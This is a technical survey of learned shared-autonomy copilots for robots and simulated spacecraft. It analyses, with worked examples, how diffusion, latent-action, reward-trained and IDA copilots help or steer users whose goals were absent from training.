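# How learned shared-autonomy systems handle user goals absent from training

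## What shared autonomy is, and what it means for a goal to be absent from training

In shared autonomy, a person and an automatic assistant control one machine together. The person gives commands, usually through a joystick or game controller, and the assistant changes them or adds to them before the machine moves. Engineers have used this approach for robot arms on wheelchairs, drones and robots that an operator drives from a distance. It lies between full teleoperation, in which the person controls every movement, and full autonomy, in which the machine acts alone. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called the person the pilot and the assistant the copilot. Later work, such as *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), still uses these terms. In simulations, a program often takes the person's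 place and is also called the pilot.

At every time step the two produce a single shared action. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, write it as a weighted average:

a = β · a_R + (1 − β) · a_H

Here a_H is the pilot's command, a_R is the copilot's, and β runs from 0 (the pilot has full control) to 1 (the copilot has full control). Other copilots add a small correction to the pilot's command, choose the command closest to the pilot's that scores well enough, or rebuild the pilot's command so that it resembles recorded expert behavior.

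The copilot usually has to do this without being told what the pilot wants. Jonnavittula and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a wheelchair-mounted arm. Suppose the arm has helped its user reach for cups, and today the user drives it toward the refrigerator door. If the software has learned only about cups, it treats the movement as a badly aimed reach for a cup and steers the arm back toward one. The user has to push against the assistance, and trying again does not help unless the system can learn from the attempts.

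### Fixed goal lists and learned copilots

In the older formulation that Reddy and colleagues describe, designers supply a set of candidate goals, a model of how the machine moves, and a model of how a person behaves given each goal. The copilot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the person's commands. After each command, it multiplies every goal's weight by the probability that a person with that goal would have given that command, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases this probability on the cosine of the angle between the pilot's command and the action that would serve the goal, which is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

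When the true goal is missing from the list, a system can become confident in a wrong one. Suppose the list holds cups A and B with equal weights, and the pilot drives toward the refrigerator. The movement is slightly aligned with the route to cup A (cosine 0.2) and points away from the route to cup B (cosine −0.5). If the likelihood is proportional to e raised to the cosine, five updates make cup A about 33 times as likely as cup B, and its weight reaches 97 percent. The refrigerator is not on the list and gets no weight, so movement toward it raises the weight of whichever cup's route it matches best. Fu and colleagues report that most existing methods assume a static goal set. Their system uses a language model to propose new candidate goals as the scene changes.

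Learned copilots can work without the list of possible goals. Reddy and colleagues' copilot takes the pilot's command as an input, alongside the machine's position and speed, and learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a copilot on recordings of successful behavior. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) trains one to prevent crashes while changing the pilot's commands as little as possible. Such help is goal-agnostic, meaning that it uses no information about the pilot's particular goal.

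Copilots that don't rely on a fixed list of goals are still limited by their training. Reddy and colleagues reward their copilot for landing at the intended site, and Schaff and Walter point out that helping with another task would require more training. Yoneda and colleagues state that the pilot's intent must have non-zero likelihood under the behavior their model has learned, so the states and actions a pilot would want have to occur in the demonstrations. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes this type of copilot much faster, but it still depends on demonstrations of the desired behavior.

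Goal-agnostic training has its own limits. The reward that Schaff and Walter use also favors slow, upright flight, which would work against a pilot who had reason to dive. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) let the copilot intervene only when its action is better than the pilot's for every possible goal. That rule needs a goal space, which is the set of goals a pilot might have as the designers define it, or a substitute for one. Checking whether a list of goals includes the refrigerator is easy, but it is much harder to check the same thing in the 10 million state-action pairs that McMahan and colleagues collected for each of their environments.

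### Test beds and surrogate pilots

Much of the evidence comes from four simulated tasks.

| Test bed | What the pilot tries to do | What the pilot controls | How an attempt can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Land a small spacecraft between two flags | A main engine and sideways thrusters | Crash, leave the area, land outside the flags, run out of time |
| Lunar Reacher | Fly the same spacecraft to a marked point above the ground | The same thrusters | Crash, leave the area, run out of time |
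| Reacher | Bring the fingertip of a two-jointed arm to a target | The turning force at each joint | Miss the target; the score is targets hit per minute |
| Block pushing | Push a block into the intended one of two zones | A simulated six-jointed arm | Push the block into the other zone, run out of time |

Tasks with the same name can differ between studies. In Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues gave the pilot six discrete commands and, for their human trials, strengthened the craft's legs against impact. Schaff and Walter used continuous thrust, and McMahan and colleagues sampled the landing zone from nine positions.

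Because training and testing take thousands of attempts, researchers often replace the person with a surrogate pilot, a program that imitates a flawed human pilot. Reddy and colleagues took a program trained to land at the site, which it can see, and corrupted its commands in one of two ways. Their laggy pilot repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step, to mimic slow reactions. Each action lasts 6.7 steps on average, or about 0.13 seconds at the game's 50 frames per second. Their noisy pilot takes a random action 30 percent of the time, like someone who hits the wrong key.

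Later papers kept the names but changed the settings. Without a copilot, the laggy pilot succeeded in 15 percent of Lunar Lander episodes in Reddy et al., 21 percent in Yoneda et al., 39 percent in Schaff and Walter, and 61 percent in McMahan et al. Improvements therefore cannot be compared directly across papers. It is safer to compare the same pilot with and without the copilot in the same version of the task.

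Surrogates also leave out much of what people do. A laggy or noisy surrogate never changes its goal, and never learns to rely on the copilot or resist it. Schaff and Walter concluded that these simple models do not capture human-like behavior well, and instead trained their main copilot with programs that imitated recordings of novice players.

### Four ways a goal can be absent

Whether a copilot is given the user's goal is separate from whether its training covered that goal. It may be given a goal that was absent from training, or it may have to infer one that appeared there thousands of times.

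In Yoneda and colleagues' block-pushing task, the goal is hidden from the copilot but familiar from training. The pilot intends to push the block into one of two zones, and the researchers remove that information from the copilot's input. The training demonstrations include pushes into both zones, so the copilot only has to respond to commands that point toward one of two behaviors it already has.

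A held-out goal is a goal of a familiar kind, such as a target position, that the designers kept out of training. It may lie inside or outside the trained range. In one Reacher test, McMahan and colleagues trained their system's value function, which judges actions, with targets at only five locations. They then tested the system on targets anywhere in the arm's reach, on a line, and in one quarter of the workspace. A test target between the five training locations is inside the trained range, and one farther out than all five would be outside it, so a single hit rate for the whole workspace mixes the two cases.

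*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example of a held-out goal outside the trained range. The researchers used a pretrained robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. The task was to put a package of cream cheese into a basket, and they moved the package step by step away from its training position. Although the instruction and the object stayed the same, the policy's success rate without human help fell sharply as the distance grew.

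A new task is a different kind of activity from any in training. Schaff and Walter had people use a copilot trained only on Lunar Lander in Lunar Reacher, where the target could be in a top corner of the screen and reaching it required maneuvers absent from training. The physics and the need to avoid crashing stayed the same, so this is a fairly mild example. Opening the refrigerator door is a harder case. Even if the door's position were added to the arm's list of goals, the hand would still have to grip the handle and pull the door open, and the arm learns neither movement by reaching for cups.

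The same test bed can fall into different categories depending on how the copilot was trained. Lunar Reacher is a new task for the copilot that Schaff and Walter trained on Lunar Lander. Yoneda and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, including Lunar Reacher, so in their experiments its targets are hidden from the copilot but covered in its training.

Papers that claim to handle unknown goals often test only goals that are hidden from the copilot but of a kind covered in training. Reddy and colleagues describe a setting in which the pilot might imagine any goal, but in their Lunar Lander experiments the unknown is the landing site's horizontal position, which they draw at random for each episode. Yoneda and colleagues likewise say that they assume no known goal space, and then draw each pilot's goal from a kind that the demonstrations cover. These experiments show that a copilot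 can help without being told the goal, but not whether it can help with goals absent from training.

A pilot can get into situations that are missing from the training data even when the goal is not. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) lists as a limitation of the diffusion copilot, the type Yoneda and colleagues built, that the pilot's states will probably differ from those in the expert demonstrations. For example, a novice heading for an ordinary landing site may be tilting at an angle that no expert reached. When a copilot fails with a new goal, some of the failure may therefore come from the pilot's flying.

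### Help, no effect and steering

When the pilot's goal was absent from training, the copilot may still help the pilot reach it more often or with less effort than alone, or it may have no effect. With an expert surrogate pilot in Reacher, for instance, McMahan and colleagues' system rarely intervened, and the pilot hit 18.8 targets per minute with or without it. That is a good result for a capable pilot, but a copilot that has no effect doesn't help a user who cannot open a refrigerator unaided.

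The third possibility is steering, in which the copilot moves the pilot toward a training mode against the pilot's aim. A training mode is a cluster of similar behavior that is common in the training data, such as reaching for a cup or pushing a block into a particular zone. Steering can be hard for an observer to notice because the movement often looks competent. For example, the arm may move smoothly to a cup the pilot did not want.

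A copilot can raise the average success rate while making unfamiliar goals harder to reach. For example, it might raise success from 50 to 90 percent on familiar goals, which make up nine out of ten attempts. On the remaining tenth, it might steer pilots away from what they want and lower success from 50 to 10 percent. The overall rate would still rise from 50 to 82 percent.

The copilot's learned behavior can also produce success without guidance from the pilot. Yoneda and colleagues paired their block-pushing copilot with a pilot that did nothing. The block reached the zone counted as correct in 41 percent of episodes, up from zero without the copilot, and 7 percent of episodes ran out of time. Episodes end only when the block reaches a zone or time runs out, so the block must have gone into the wrong zone in the remaining 53 percent or so. This is not steering, because a pilot that does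 nothing has no aim to override, but it shows how strongly the copilot pulls toward the outcomes in its training data.

Something similar may have happened with people. In McMahan and colleagues' Lunar Lander trials, a standard diffusion copilot raised participants' success rate from 14.0 to 68.2 percent. Landings outside the flags also rose, from 0.2 to 14.4 percent, which the success rate alone would hide. Steering is not the only possible explanation for this increase. Participants flying alone crashed in 85.8 percent of attempts, so some of the stray landings were probably crashes that the copilot had softened. Landings clustered at other sites used in training would point to steering, while landings scattered just beyond the flags would suggest that the pilots had missed.

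## Analysis of copilots learned from demonstrations

Simple arithmetic can show that the pull toward training modes comes partly from how a copilot computes its actions. This holds for two designs that learn from recorded demonstrations: the diffusion copilot of Yoneda and colleagues, which rewrites the pilot's command, and a latent-action decoder, which turns a small joystick movement into the motion of a whole robot arm.

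### How the diffusion copilot rebuilds a command

A diffusion model learns to produce samples that resemble its training data by learning to remove noise. For Lunar Lander and Lunar Reacher, Yoneda and colleagues recorded 10 million steps of flight by an expert program, discarded the failed episodes, and deleted the goal's location from the recorded states. They added random noise of varying strength to the recorded actions and trained a small neural network to estimate that noise from the noisy action, the state and the noise level.

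In use, the copilot repeats four operations at every time step:

1. It multiplies the forward diffusion ratio γ, a setting between 0 and 1, by the number of noise levels, which is 50 in these experiments. A ratio of 0.4 gives level 20.
2. It adds the amount of noise that belongs to that level to the pilot's command.
3. It removes noise in 20 small steps. Each step uses the network's estimate for the current state and, except at the last one, adds a little fresh noise.
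4. It sends the result to the machine.

The noise in operation 2 follows the formula

ã = √q · a_H + √(1 − q) · ε

Here a_H is the pilot's command, ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and q is the share of the command's variance that remains. When γ is 0, q is 1 and the command passes through unchanged. When γ is 1, the command is almost entirely replaced by noise, and the copilot produces an action that an expert might have taken in that state for any goal. Yoneda and colleagues describe the choice of γ as a trade-off between fidelity (how close the executed action is to the pilot's command) and conformity (how much it resembles the demonstrations).

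Yoneda explains in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* that if some expert drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, an ordinary network trained to minimize its average squared error will predict a path between the two and drive into the obstacle. A diffusion model can learn both options and choose one.

The copilot uses the pilot's command to choose among clusters of demonstrated actions. Yoneda and colleagues interpret each cluster as one possible intention and treat actions outside the clusters as undesirable. A novice's mistake falls outside the clusters, but so does a deliberate command for something no expert demonstrated.

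### A command between two clusters

Suppose that in some state the demonstrated actions form two clusters of equal size, one around −1 (hard left) and one around +1 (hard right), each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pilot commands 0.3. A denoiser that has learned the demonstrations perfectly samples its output from the demonstrated actions that could have produced the noisy value, in proportion to how likely each is.

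With 80 percent of the signal variance kept, the noisy command x has a mean of 0.27 (√0.8 × 0.3) and a standard deviation of 0.45 (√0.2). After the same scaling and noise, the clusters sit at −0.89 and +0.89, each with a variance of 0.208. The odds of the right-hand cluster over the left-hand one are e^(8.6x), or about 10 to 1 at x = 0.27. But the noise makes x negative about 27 percent of the time, which favors the left-hand cluster. Averaged over the noise, the action ends near +1 about 71 percent of the time and near −1 the other 29 percent.

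With 99 percent kept, the noise has a spread of only 0.1 and rarely changes the command's sign. The denoiser then combines the noisy command, centered at 0.3, with the right-hand cluster, centered at 1. Both have a spread of about 0.1, so the denoiser weights them about equally and its output averages 0.65, which matches neither the pilot's command nor any expert's action.

| Signal variance kept | Chance of ending on the right | Average result when it does |
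|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.65 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 71% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 59% | 1.00 |

None of these settings both corrects errors and preserves an intended 0.3. One pilot might mean to go hard right but slip to 0.3, while another wants exactly 0.3. In the same state, the copilot receives the same number from both, so it must treat them alike. At 99.9 percent, the second pilot gets roughly the intended action, but the first gets almost no help. At 95 percent, the copilot usually outputs 0.90, which helps the first pilot but pushes the second well off course. A copilot that also used earlier commands might tell the two pilots apart, but this algorithm uses only the current state and command.

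The table's values are in the range that Yoneda and colleagues used, with γ set to 0.4 for Lunar Lander and 0.2 for block pushing. Their noise schedule follows a sigmoid curve. If it covers the common range from −6 to 6, a γ of 0.4 keeps about 76 percent of the signal variance and a γ of 0.2 keeps about 97.5 percent.

### What a limit on one action leaves open

Yoneda and colleagues also give a bound on how far one executed action, a_S, can lie from the command. With probability at least 1 − δ,

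‖a_H − a_S‖² ≤ σ² · (M · σ² + d + 2√(−d · ln δ) − 2 ln δ)

where σ is the size of the noise at the chosen level, d is the number of components in the action, and M is a constant that reflects the largest output the denoising network can give. Since σ grows with γ, a larger ratio allows a larger change. The researchers borrowed the bound from work on image editing that used a different noise formula from theirs. They say that the two formulas share the same mathematical intuition, so the bound is better read as a guide to the trend than as a proof about their copilot.

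The bound is also loose. In the two-cluster example with 80 percent kept, the matching value of σ² is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a one-component action and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a move of about 1.6 even with M = 0. Moving from 0.3 to −1 is a change of only 1.3, so the bound permits an action in the opposite direction from the command.

The bound is even less informative about where the machine ends up. It holds for a single time step with probability at least 1 − δ, and a Lunar Lander episode can last 1,000 steps. With δ = 0.05, an average of up to 50 steps in such an episode could exceed the bound. Covering all 1,000 steps with 95 percent confidence by the usual method of adding up the failure probabilities requires δ = 0.00005, which increases the allowed distance by about 60 percent.

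A setting that changes individual actions more can cause less drift overall. Suppose the machine's position is the running total of its actions and the two clusters are the same everywhere. After 100 commands of 0.3, an unassisted machine has moved 30 units. With 99 percent kept, it moves about 65. With 80 percent kept, individual actions are much further from the command, but the machine moves only about 41 units because the jumps to the left partly cancel the jumps to the right.

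A pilot who noticed the drift at 99 percent could compensate by commanding about 0.07. The average action would return to 0.30, but the copilot would produce about +0.56 three times out of four and −0.53 otherwise, which a person holding a joystick would feel as jerking.

In real tasks the clusters also change with the state, which can remove the cancellation. Near the middle of a table, experts may have pushed a block either way, but once the block is close to the left-hand zone, most demonstrations continue to the left. A few chance movements to the left can therefore change which demonstrations the copilot draws on. The pilot's commands also change as the pilot reacts to the new position. Each action could stay close to the pilot's command at that moment while the whole path ended somewhere the pilot would never have gone alone.

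### When the demonstrations lack the pilot's intent

Yoneda and colleagues assume that the pilot's intent has non-zero likelihood under the demonstrations, and their method strictly requires this. With an ideal denoiser, an action that has zero probability in the demonstrations has zero probability in the output, whatever the noise level. The pilot could therefore execute such an action only by turning the assistance off.

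Non-zero likelihood is necessary but far from sufficient. The normal distributions in the two-cluster example never reach zero, so a command of 0.3 formally satisfies the assumption. But it lies seven standard deviations from the center of the nearest cluster, where the density is about 44 billion times lower than at the peak. In practice, the result depends on how common the intended action is compared with the alternatives and how much noise the copilot adds.

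Now suppose 1 percent of the demonstrations in the example form a third cluster around 0.3, with the same spread of 0.1, and the rest divide equally between −1 and +1. With 99 percent of the signal kept, the copilot leaves a command of 0.3 in its own cluster about 98 percent of the time. With 80 percent kept, it does so only about 3 percent of the time. A few demonstrations of an unusual action can therefore be enough to preserve it when little noise is added, but with more noise the copilot mostly replaces it with a common action.

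Commands toward a familiar goal can also become less likely to reach it. In the two-cluster example, if nine out of ten demonstrations are on the left, a command of 0.3 with 80 percent kept ends near +1 only about half the time, down from 71 percent.

The demonstrations must also cover the intended action in the state where the pilot wants it. If they show an arm moving upward beside a cupboard but never beside a refrigerator, the denoising network has to extrapolate when the pilot wants to move upward beside a refrigerator. The calculation above assumes a perfect denoiser, so it can't be used to predict the network's output there. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that such unfamiliar states mattered little in their tests, possibly because corrected actions tend to bring the machine back to states like those in the demonstrations. This tendency helps a novice who is tumbling toward an ordinary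 landing site, but it would also steer a pilot who wants to go somewhere new back toward familiar states.

Sun and colleagues argue that the fresh noise in each denoising step can push the result into an undesirable mode, so their later diffusion copilot adds none. It treats the pilot's command as an already noisy expert action and maps it to a clean one in a single step. In the two-cluster example, with a noise level equivalent to 80 percent kept, an ideal version of this mapping turns 0.3 into about 0.86 every time. This removes the accidental jumps to −1, but a pilot who wanted 0.3 still doesn't get it.

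Sun and colleagues also built a variant that predicts the next state from the pilot's command and gives the denoiser the direction of the predicted change in state, as a sign of the pilot's short-term intent. This gives the copilot more information about the pilot than a single action does. However, all the directions used in training came from expert transitions, so the network did not learn to handle directions that no expert took.

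The driving system in *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) uses partial diffusion to hand control from the human driver to the copilot. At each denoising step, it also adjusts the action using the gradient of a safety certificate, a function that scores how safe a situation is. The gradient can move an action away from danger, but it contains no information about where the driver wants to go, so it doesn't particularly help with an unfamiliar destination.

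### Latent actions and the motions a joystick can reach

A diffusion copilot starts with a command that already specifies how the machine should move. Users of many assistive arms can't specify a full movement at once, because the arm has more joints than the controller has axes. A common solution is mode switching, where the joystick moves the hand sideways in one mode, moves it up and down in another, and rotates it in a third. Cutting a piece of tofu this way takes many switches.

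A latent action is a low-dimensional command that a learned decoder turns into full robot motion. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, trained such decoders with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. The encoder reduces each demonstrated joint motion to one or two numbers, written z, and the decoder φ rebuilds the motion from z and the arm's current state s. Training reduces the squared error between the demonstrated motion a and the rebuilt one:

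‖a − φ(z, s)‖²

Some of the researchers' models add a penalty that keeps the values of z in a regular pattern. After training, the joystick replaces the encoder and supplies z. Because the decoder also uses the state, the same joystick push can move a cup across the table at one moment and tilt it at another. The researchers trained the decoder for a cooking task on less than seven minutes of demonstrations.

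When a user controls a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick, the decoder's possible outputs in any one state form at most a two-dimensional surface within the seven-dimensional space of joint motions. The user can choose any motion on that surface, but no others in that state.

This does not by itself limit where the arm can eventually go. A car has only two controls, steering and speed, but a driver can combine them over time to reach any position and heading in an open parking lot, because the available movements change as the car turns. A state-dependent decoder can work the same way. With two inputs, older methods that use one fixed linear mapping can only move the joints within a single plane through the starting configuration.

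The demonstrations matter more than the number of joystick axes. Suppose every demonstration slid the hand across a table at constant height, and the decoder learned this exactly, so one joystick axis moves the hand left and right and the other moves it forward and back. Then no input ever changes the hand's height, and the user cannot reach a shelf 40 centimeters above the table. A real decoder may produce some accidental upward movement, but the user could not reliably control it. If a few demonstrations had lifted the hand, the user might be able to reach the shelf, depending on where the demonstrations lifted it and whether the decoder kept that movement separate from the others.

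### What the controllability condition covers

Losey and colleagues introduce controllability to mean that some sequence of latent actions moves the robot to the desired state. Their formal definition is narrower, requiring such a sequence only between each pair of states in the demonstration data. It covers reaching a shelf only if the arm reached that shelf in a demonstration.

Controllability is also a design goal, which the training method doesn't guarantee. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021), a longer treatment of the method, argues that minimizing the reconstruction error ensures that the robot can reproduce the demonstrations and is therefore controllable. But reproducing the demonstrations is not quite enough. Suppose one demonstration moves from a rest position to a plate and another from the same rest position to a glass. A robot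 that can replay both may still be unable to move from the plate to the glass or back to rest, which controllability also requires.

In the extreme case where the data contain only one action for a given state, a decoder could produce that action whatever the joystick does and still have zero reconstruction error there. The user could then replay the demonstration but not stop or reverse it.

The simulations in Losey and colleagues' 2019 paper suggest that real training does much better than this extreme. In one simulation, a five-jointed arm had to move its hand along a sine wave using a single input. The researchers picked 1,000 random pairs of states along the wave and searched for inputs that would take the arm from one to the other. With two state-dependent decoders, the arm's final distance from the target averaged 5.6 and 11.1 percent of its distance with a fixed linear mapping. However,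 the start and target states came from the same distribution as the training data, so the results show that the decoders can connect familiar states but not what happens on the way to an unfamiliar one.

The same researchers report some evidence on the second question. Latent actions became erratic in configurations without demonstrations, and one participant who turned the arm upside down could not bring it back.

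### Adding a list of goals

*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) combines the decoder with the older approach, in which the robot infers a goal from a fixed list and moves toward it. The decoder also takes the robot's confidence in each goal as input. While the robot is uncertain, the user chooses between goals with the joystick. Once it is confident, the user controls details such as cutting or scooping with the same joystick.

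They prove that, when the user and the robot have equal weight, the distance ‖e‖ between the arm and the user's goal shrinks whenever

b · ‖e‖ > σ_h + (1 − b) · σ_r

where b is the robot's confidence in that goal, σ_h is an upper limit on the size of the decoded motion, and σ_r is the distance to the farthest other goal. As b approaches 1, the arm moves to within σ_h of the goal, even if the user's input is poor.

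If the goal is missing from the list, however, b is 0, so the left side is always 0 and the condition never holds. The guarantee that protects users with expected goals then favors the wrong goal. Suppose the user wants the refrigerator and the robot has become certain that the goal is a cup. As long as it stays certain, the arm moves toward the cup whenever it is farther away than σ_h. The user can move the arm within that distance with the joystick but cannot keep it farther away for long.

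Jeon and colleagues recognized that users can change their minds, which is part of this problem. In simulations, once the robot had become confident that the user wanted the wrong cup, the user could not switch to another. The researchers added a training term that rewards the decoder for offering, in every state, some input toward each goal, and the simulated users could then switch. The term covers only the goals on the list, so it does not reward the decoder for keeping a movement toward the refrigerator available.

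They also considered a new plate that appears after training, and noted that the decoder might have no action that moves toward it. Their solution is to borrow from a familiar goal:

1. The robot converts its position relative to the new goal into the matching position relative to a known one.
2. The decoder interprets the joystick input as if the arm were there.
3. The robot converts the resulting motion back and carries it out.

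Jeon and colleagues tested this conversion on a real robot arm, with simulated users reaching for coffee cups in new places. Without the conversion, the arm reached only the cup it had trained with, so its error equaled the full distance between the two cups. With it, the error fell to about 11 percent of that distance. A decoder can therefore serve a held-out goal if someone supplies the goal's location and the motion needed there is the same, but the conversion does not add new skills.

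### Overriding a command and being unable to express it

The two designs can fail the same user in different ways. In a robot-arm task that Yoneda and colleagues used, two joysticks set the hand's velocity in all three directions. The pilot can therefore always command an upward movement, although the copilot may replace it. Setting γ to 0 leaves the pilot's command unchanged, so such a system could return control whenever it failed to recognize the goal, if it could detect that failure.

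In the latent-action example where all demonstrations stayed on the table, the user has no joystick input for moving the robot up. Reducing the robot's share of control to zero does not help, because the decoder still translates every input. The user needs a different interface, such as the mode-switching joystick. Losey and colleagues therefore propose combining latent actions with standard teleoperation, so that the robot could decide when latent actions are useful. The user would then recover the missing movement, but control would be slower and more tiring.

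The two failures also look different in the logs. When a copilot overrides a command, an engineer can measure the gap between the command and the executed action. When a decoder has no upward motion, the logged motion exactly matches the one the decoder assigns to the joystick input. The system therefore appears to follow the user perfectly, even though the user had no way to command the motion they needed.

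When a system combines the two forms of help, the missing movement also affects the robot's inference. The robot that Jeon and colleagues describe updates its belief about the goal from the decoded motion. A user trying to reach the shelf can produce only sideways and forward movements, which the robot interprets as attempts to reach something on the table.

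## Analysis of copilots trained on rewards, constraints or value estimates

Unlike the diffusion copilot, a copilot that estimates the consequences of an action can accept a command that no expert demonstrated. Whether it accepts one for an unfamiliar goal depends on which goals were used to form the estimate. Reddy and colleagues used a reward for completing the training task, Schaff and Walter used a reward that does not depend on the goal, and McMahan and colleagues made a separate estimate for each goal in a goal space.

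### Choosing the nearest action that scores well enough

Reddy and colleagues trained their copilot by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value Q of each action. Q is the total reward the machine can expect after taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. At each time step the copilot does the following:

1. It subtracts the value of the worst available action from the value of every action, which gives scores Q′ that start at 0.
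2. It keeps the actions for which Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α) · Q′(a*), where a* is the best action and α is a setting between 0 and 1.
3. Among those, it executes the action most similar to the pilot's command.

When α is 0, only the best action remains, so the copilot flies alone, and when α is 1, every action remains, so the pilot's command always goes through. In Lunar Lander, each command has a steering part (left, right or off) and an engine part (on or off), and similarity is the number of parts that match.

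The reward includes a bonus for landing at the intended site, penalties for speed and tilt throughout the flight, and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the area. The copilot does not observe the site, but every pilot it trained with wanted to land somewhere on the ground, so its value estimates favor actions that lead to a landing.

Suppose a pilot close to the ground wants to climb to a point at the upper right, so they steer right and fire the main engine. Suppose also that the best action, drifting down with everything off, scores 10, steering right with the engine off scores 7, the pilot's command scores 3, and every other command with the engine on also scores below 4. At α = 0.6, the setting Reddy and colleagues used for their Lunar Lander trials with people, an action needs a score of at least 4. The copilot therefore replaces the pilot's command with the closest allowed one,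 steering right with the engine off, and the craft moves sideways but never climbs. At α = 0.8 the threshold falls to 2 and the pilot can climb, but the copilot also doesn't correct a novice who fires the engine by mistake in the same state.

Because the copilot takes the pilot's command as an input, it also learns what pilots usually intend by their commands. In training, a pilot near the ground who fires the main engine is probably trying to slow a descent. A copilot that has learned this may respond to an attempt to climb by helping the pilot land softly.

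The threshold is relative to the range of values in each state, so the copilot applies it however little the actions differ in value. If the best action is worth 100 and the worst 99.9, a copilot with α = 0.6 still rejects every action in the bottom 40 percent of that range. It can therefore override a pilot with an unusual goal even when it estimates that all the actions are almost equally good.

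The part of the reward that designers consider general can also contain a training goal. Reddy and colleagues tested their method on a real drone that had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object of the pilot's choice. Only the choice of object was hidden from the copilot. The general part of the reward penalized distance from the pad, because every pilot was assumed to want to get there. The pilot had full control while pressing a key (α = 1), and the copilot had control otherwise (α = 0). A pilot who wanted to inspect something across the room could fly there, but once they released the keys, a copilot that had learned to return to the pad would take over.

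The user supplies the final reward, which can be just a report of success or failure, so a user could in principle teach this copilot a new goal. The drawback is the number of attempts needed. Training with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander took between 236 and 800 episodes.

The recent paper *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* describes a copilot that adds a correction to the pilot's command and is not given the set of possible goals. Its reward combines general terms with a signal for success at a specific task, so the corrections it learns still depend on what counted as success in training.

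### Correcting only as much as a constraint requires

Schaff and Walter left the landing bonus out of the copilot's reward altogether. Their copilot adds a correction a_r to the pilot's command, and they train it to solve the following problem:

minimize E[‖a_r‖] subject to J ≥ d

Here E[‖a_r‖] is the average size of the correction, J is the expected total of a goal-agnostic reward, and d is a threshold that the designers choose. Minimizing the correction keeps the copilot from satisfying the constraint by canceling the pilot's commands and holding the vehicle still, which would avoid every collision.

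The copilot is trained to minimize E[‖a_r‖] + λ · (d − J), which combines the two aims. The weight λ rises while the reward J is below the threshold d and falls when J exceeds it. The copilot thus learns to make corrections where they raise the reward most.

A copilot that prevents crashes should carry over to new goals, because a crash is equally bad whether the pilot was heading for a landing site or a point in the air. Schaff and Walter expected such a copilot to help even pilots who change their minds or invent a new goal partway, such as a driver who decides to pull into a parking space. The pilot decides where to go, so the copilot needs no list of destinations.

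This argument holds only if the new goal can be reached without doing what the reward penalizes. Schaff and Walter's Lunar Lander reward favors slow, upright flight and also penalizes crashing, leaving the area and using fuel. Their drone reward similarly favors slow, level flight, but a drone has to tilt to accelerate sideways.

A learned restriction on tilt could make a drone too slow to reach a goal in time. A drone that holds its height while tilted at 27 degrees accelerates sideways at about 5 meters per second squared. Ignoring air resistance and the time needed to change its tilt, it can start from rest, travel 50 meters and stop in about 6.3 seconds. If the copilot has learned to keep the tilt below 10 degrees, the acceleration falls to about 1.7 meters per second squared and the same trip takes almost 11 seconds, so no pilot could complete it within 8 seconds.

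How strongly such a term opposes a fast maneuver also depends on its form. If the term penalizes every moment spent at high speed, the copilot loses reward throughout a dive. If it instead penalizes each increase in speed and rewards each reduction, the copilot recovers most of the lost reward when the craft slows down.

Designers could keep only the penalty for crashing, which would allow dives and steep turns. But even a rule against collisions excludes some goals, because an arm that must avoid all contact cannot grip a refrigerator handle. If designers allow contact, the constraint no longer prevents the user from opening the door, but it doesn't help them do it. Fu and colleagues point out that copilots of this kind, like others that correct individual actions, do not work out what task the person intends or plan the steps it requires.

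The training pilots also influence what the copilot treats as dangerous. J is an average over episodes in which a surrogate pilot gives the commands, both before and after each correction. If dives near the ground nearly always ended in a crash in those episodes because the surrogate pilots could not pull up, the copilot learns to stop such dives. It then also corrects a skilled pilot who planned to pull up in time, although the reward does not penalize the maneuver itself. Maneuvers that no training pilot attempted affect neither the average correction nor the average reward, so training does not determine how the copilot will respond to them.

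In one of Schaff and Walter's simulations, the average reward improved while the pilot's success rate fell. They trained a drone copilot with a laggy pilot and tested it with a pilot of the same kind. Crashes fell from 23.4 to 0.8 percent of episodes, and the average reward rose from −24 to −0.3, but the share of episodes in which the pilot reached the target fell from 67.6 to 6.0 percent. Most of the remaining episodes must have run out of time. The copilot had learned to stabilize the drone so strongly that the pilot could rarely take it anywhere. Other copilots in the study did not have this problem, so the objective does not always lead to it.

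### Overriding only when every known goal favors it

Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), the system that McMahan and colleagues built, does not blend commands. At each step it executes either the pilot's action a_p or the action a_c that a diffusion copilot proposes. To choose, it uses the value function of an expert program that could see the goal during training. Q(s, a | g) is the expected total reward if the machine takes action a in state s and the expert then pursues goal g. The system compares the two actions for every goal in the goal space G* and averages the results:

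A = (1 / |G*|) · Σ sign[ Q(s, a_c | g) − Q(s, a_p | g) ]

The sum runs over all goals g in G*, and |G*| is the number of goals. Each goal contributes +1 if the copilot's action is better, −1 if the pilot's is better, and 0 if they tie. McMahan and colleagues call A the copilot advantage. IDA overrides the pilot only when A equals 1, which means the copilot's action is better for every goal. If the goals are continuous, IDA samples 1,000 of them, which takes about 3 milliseconds on a graphics card.

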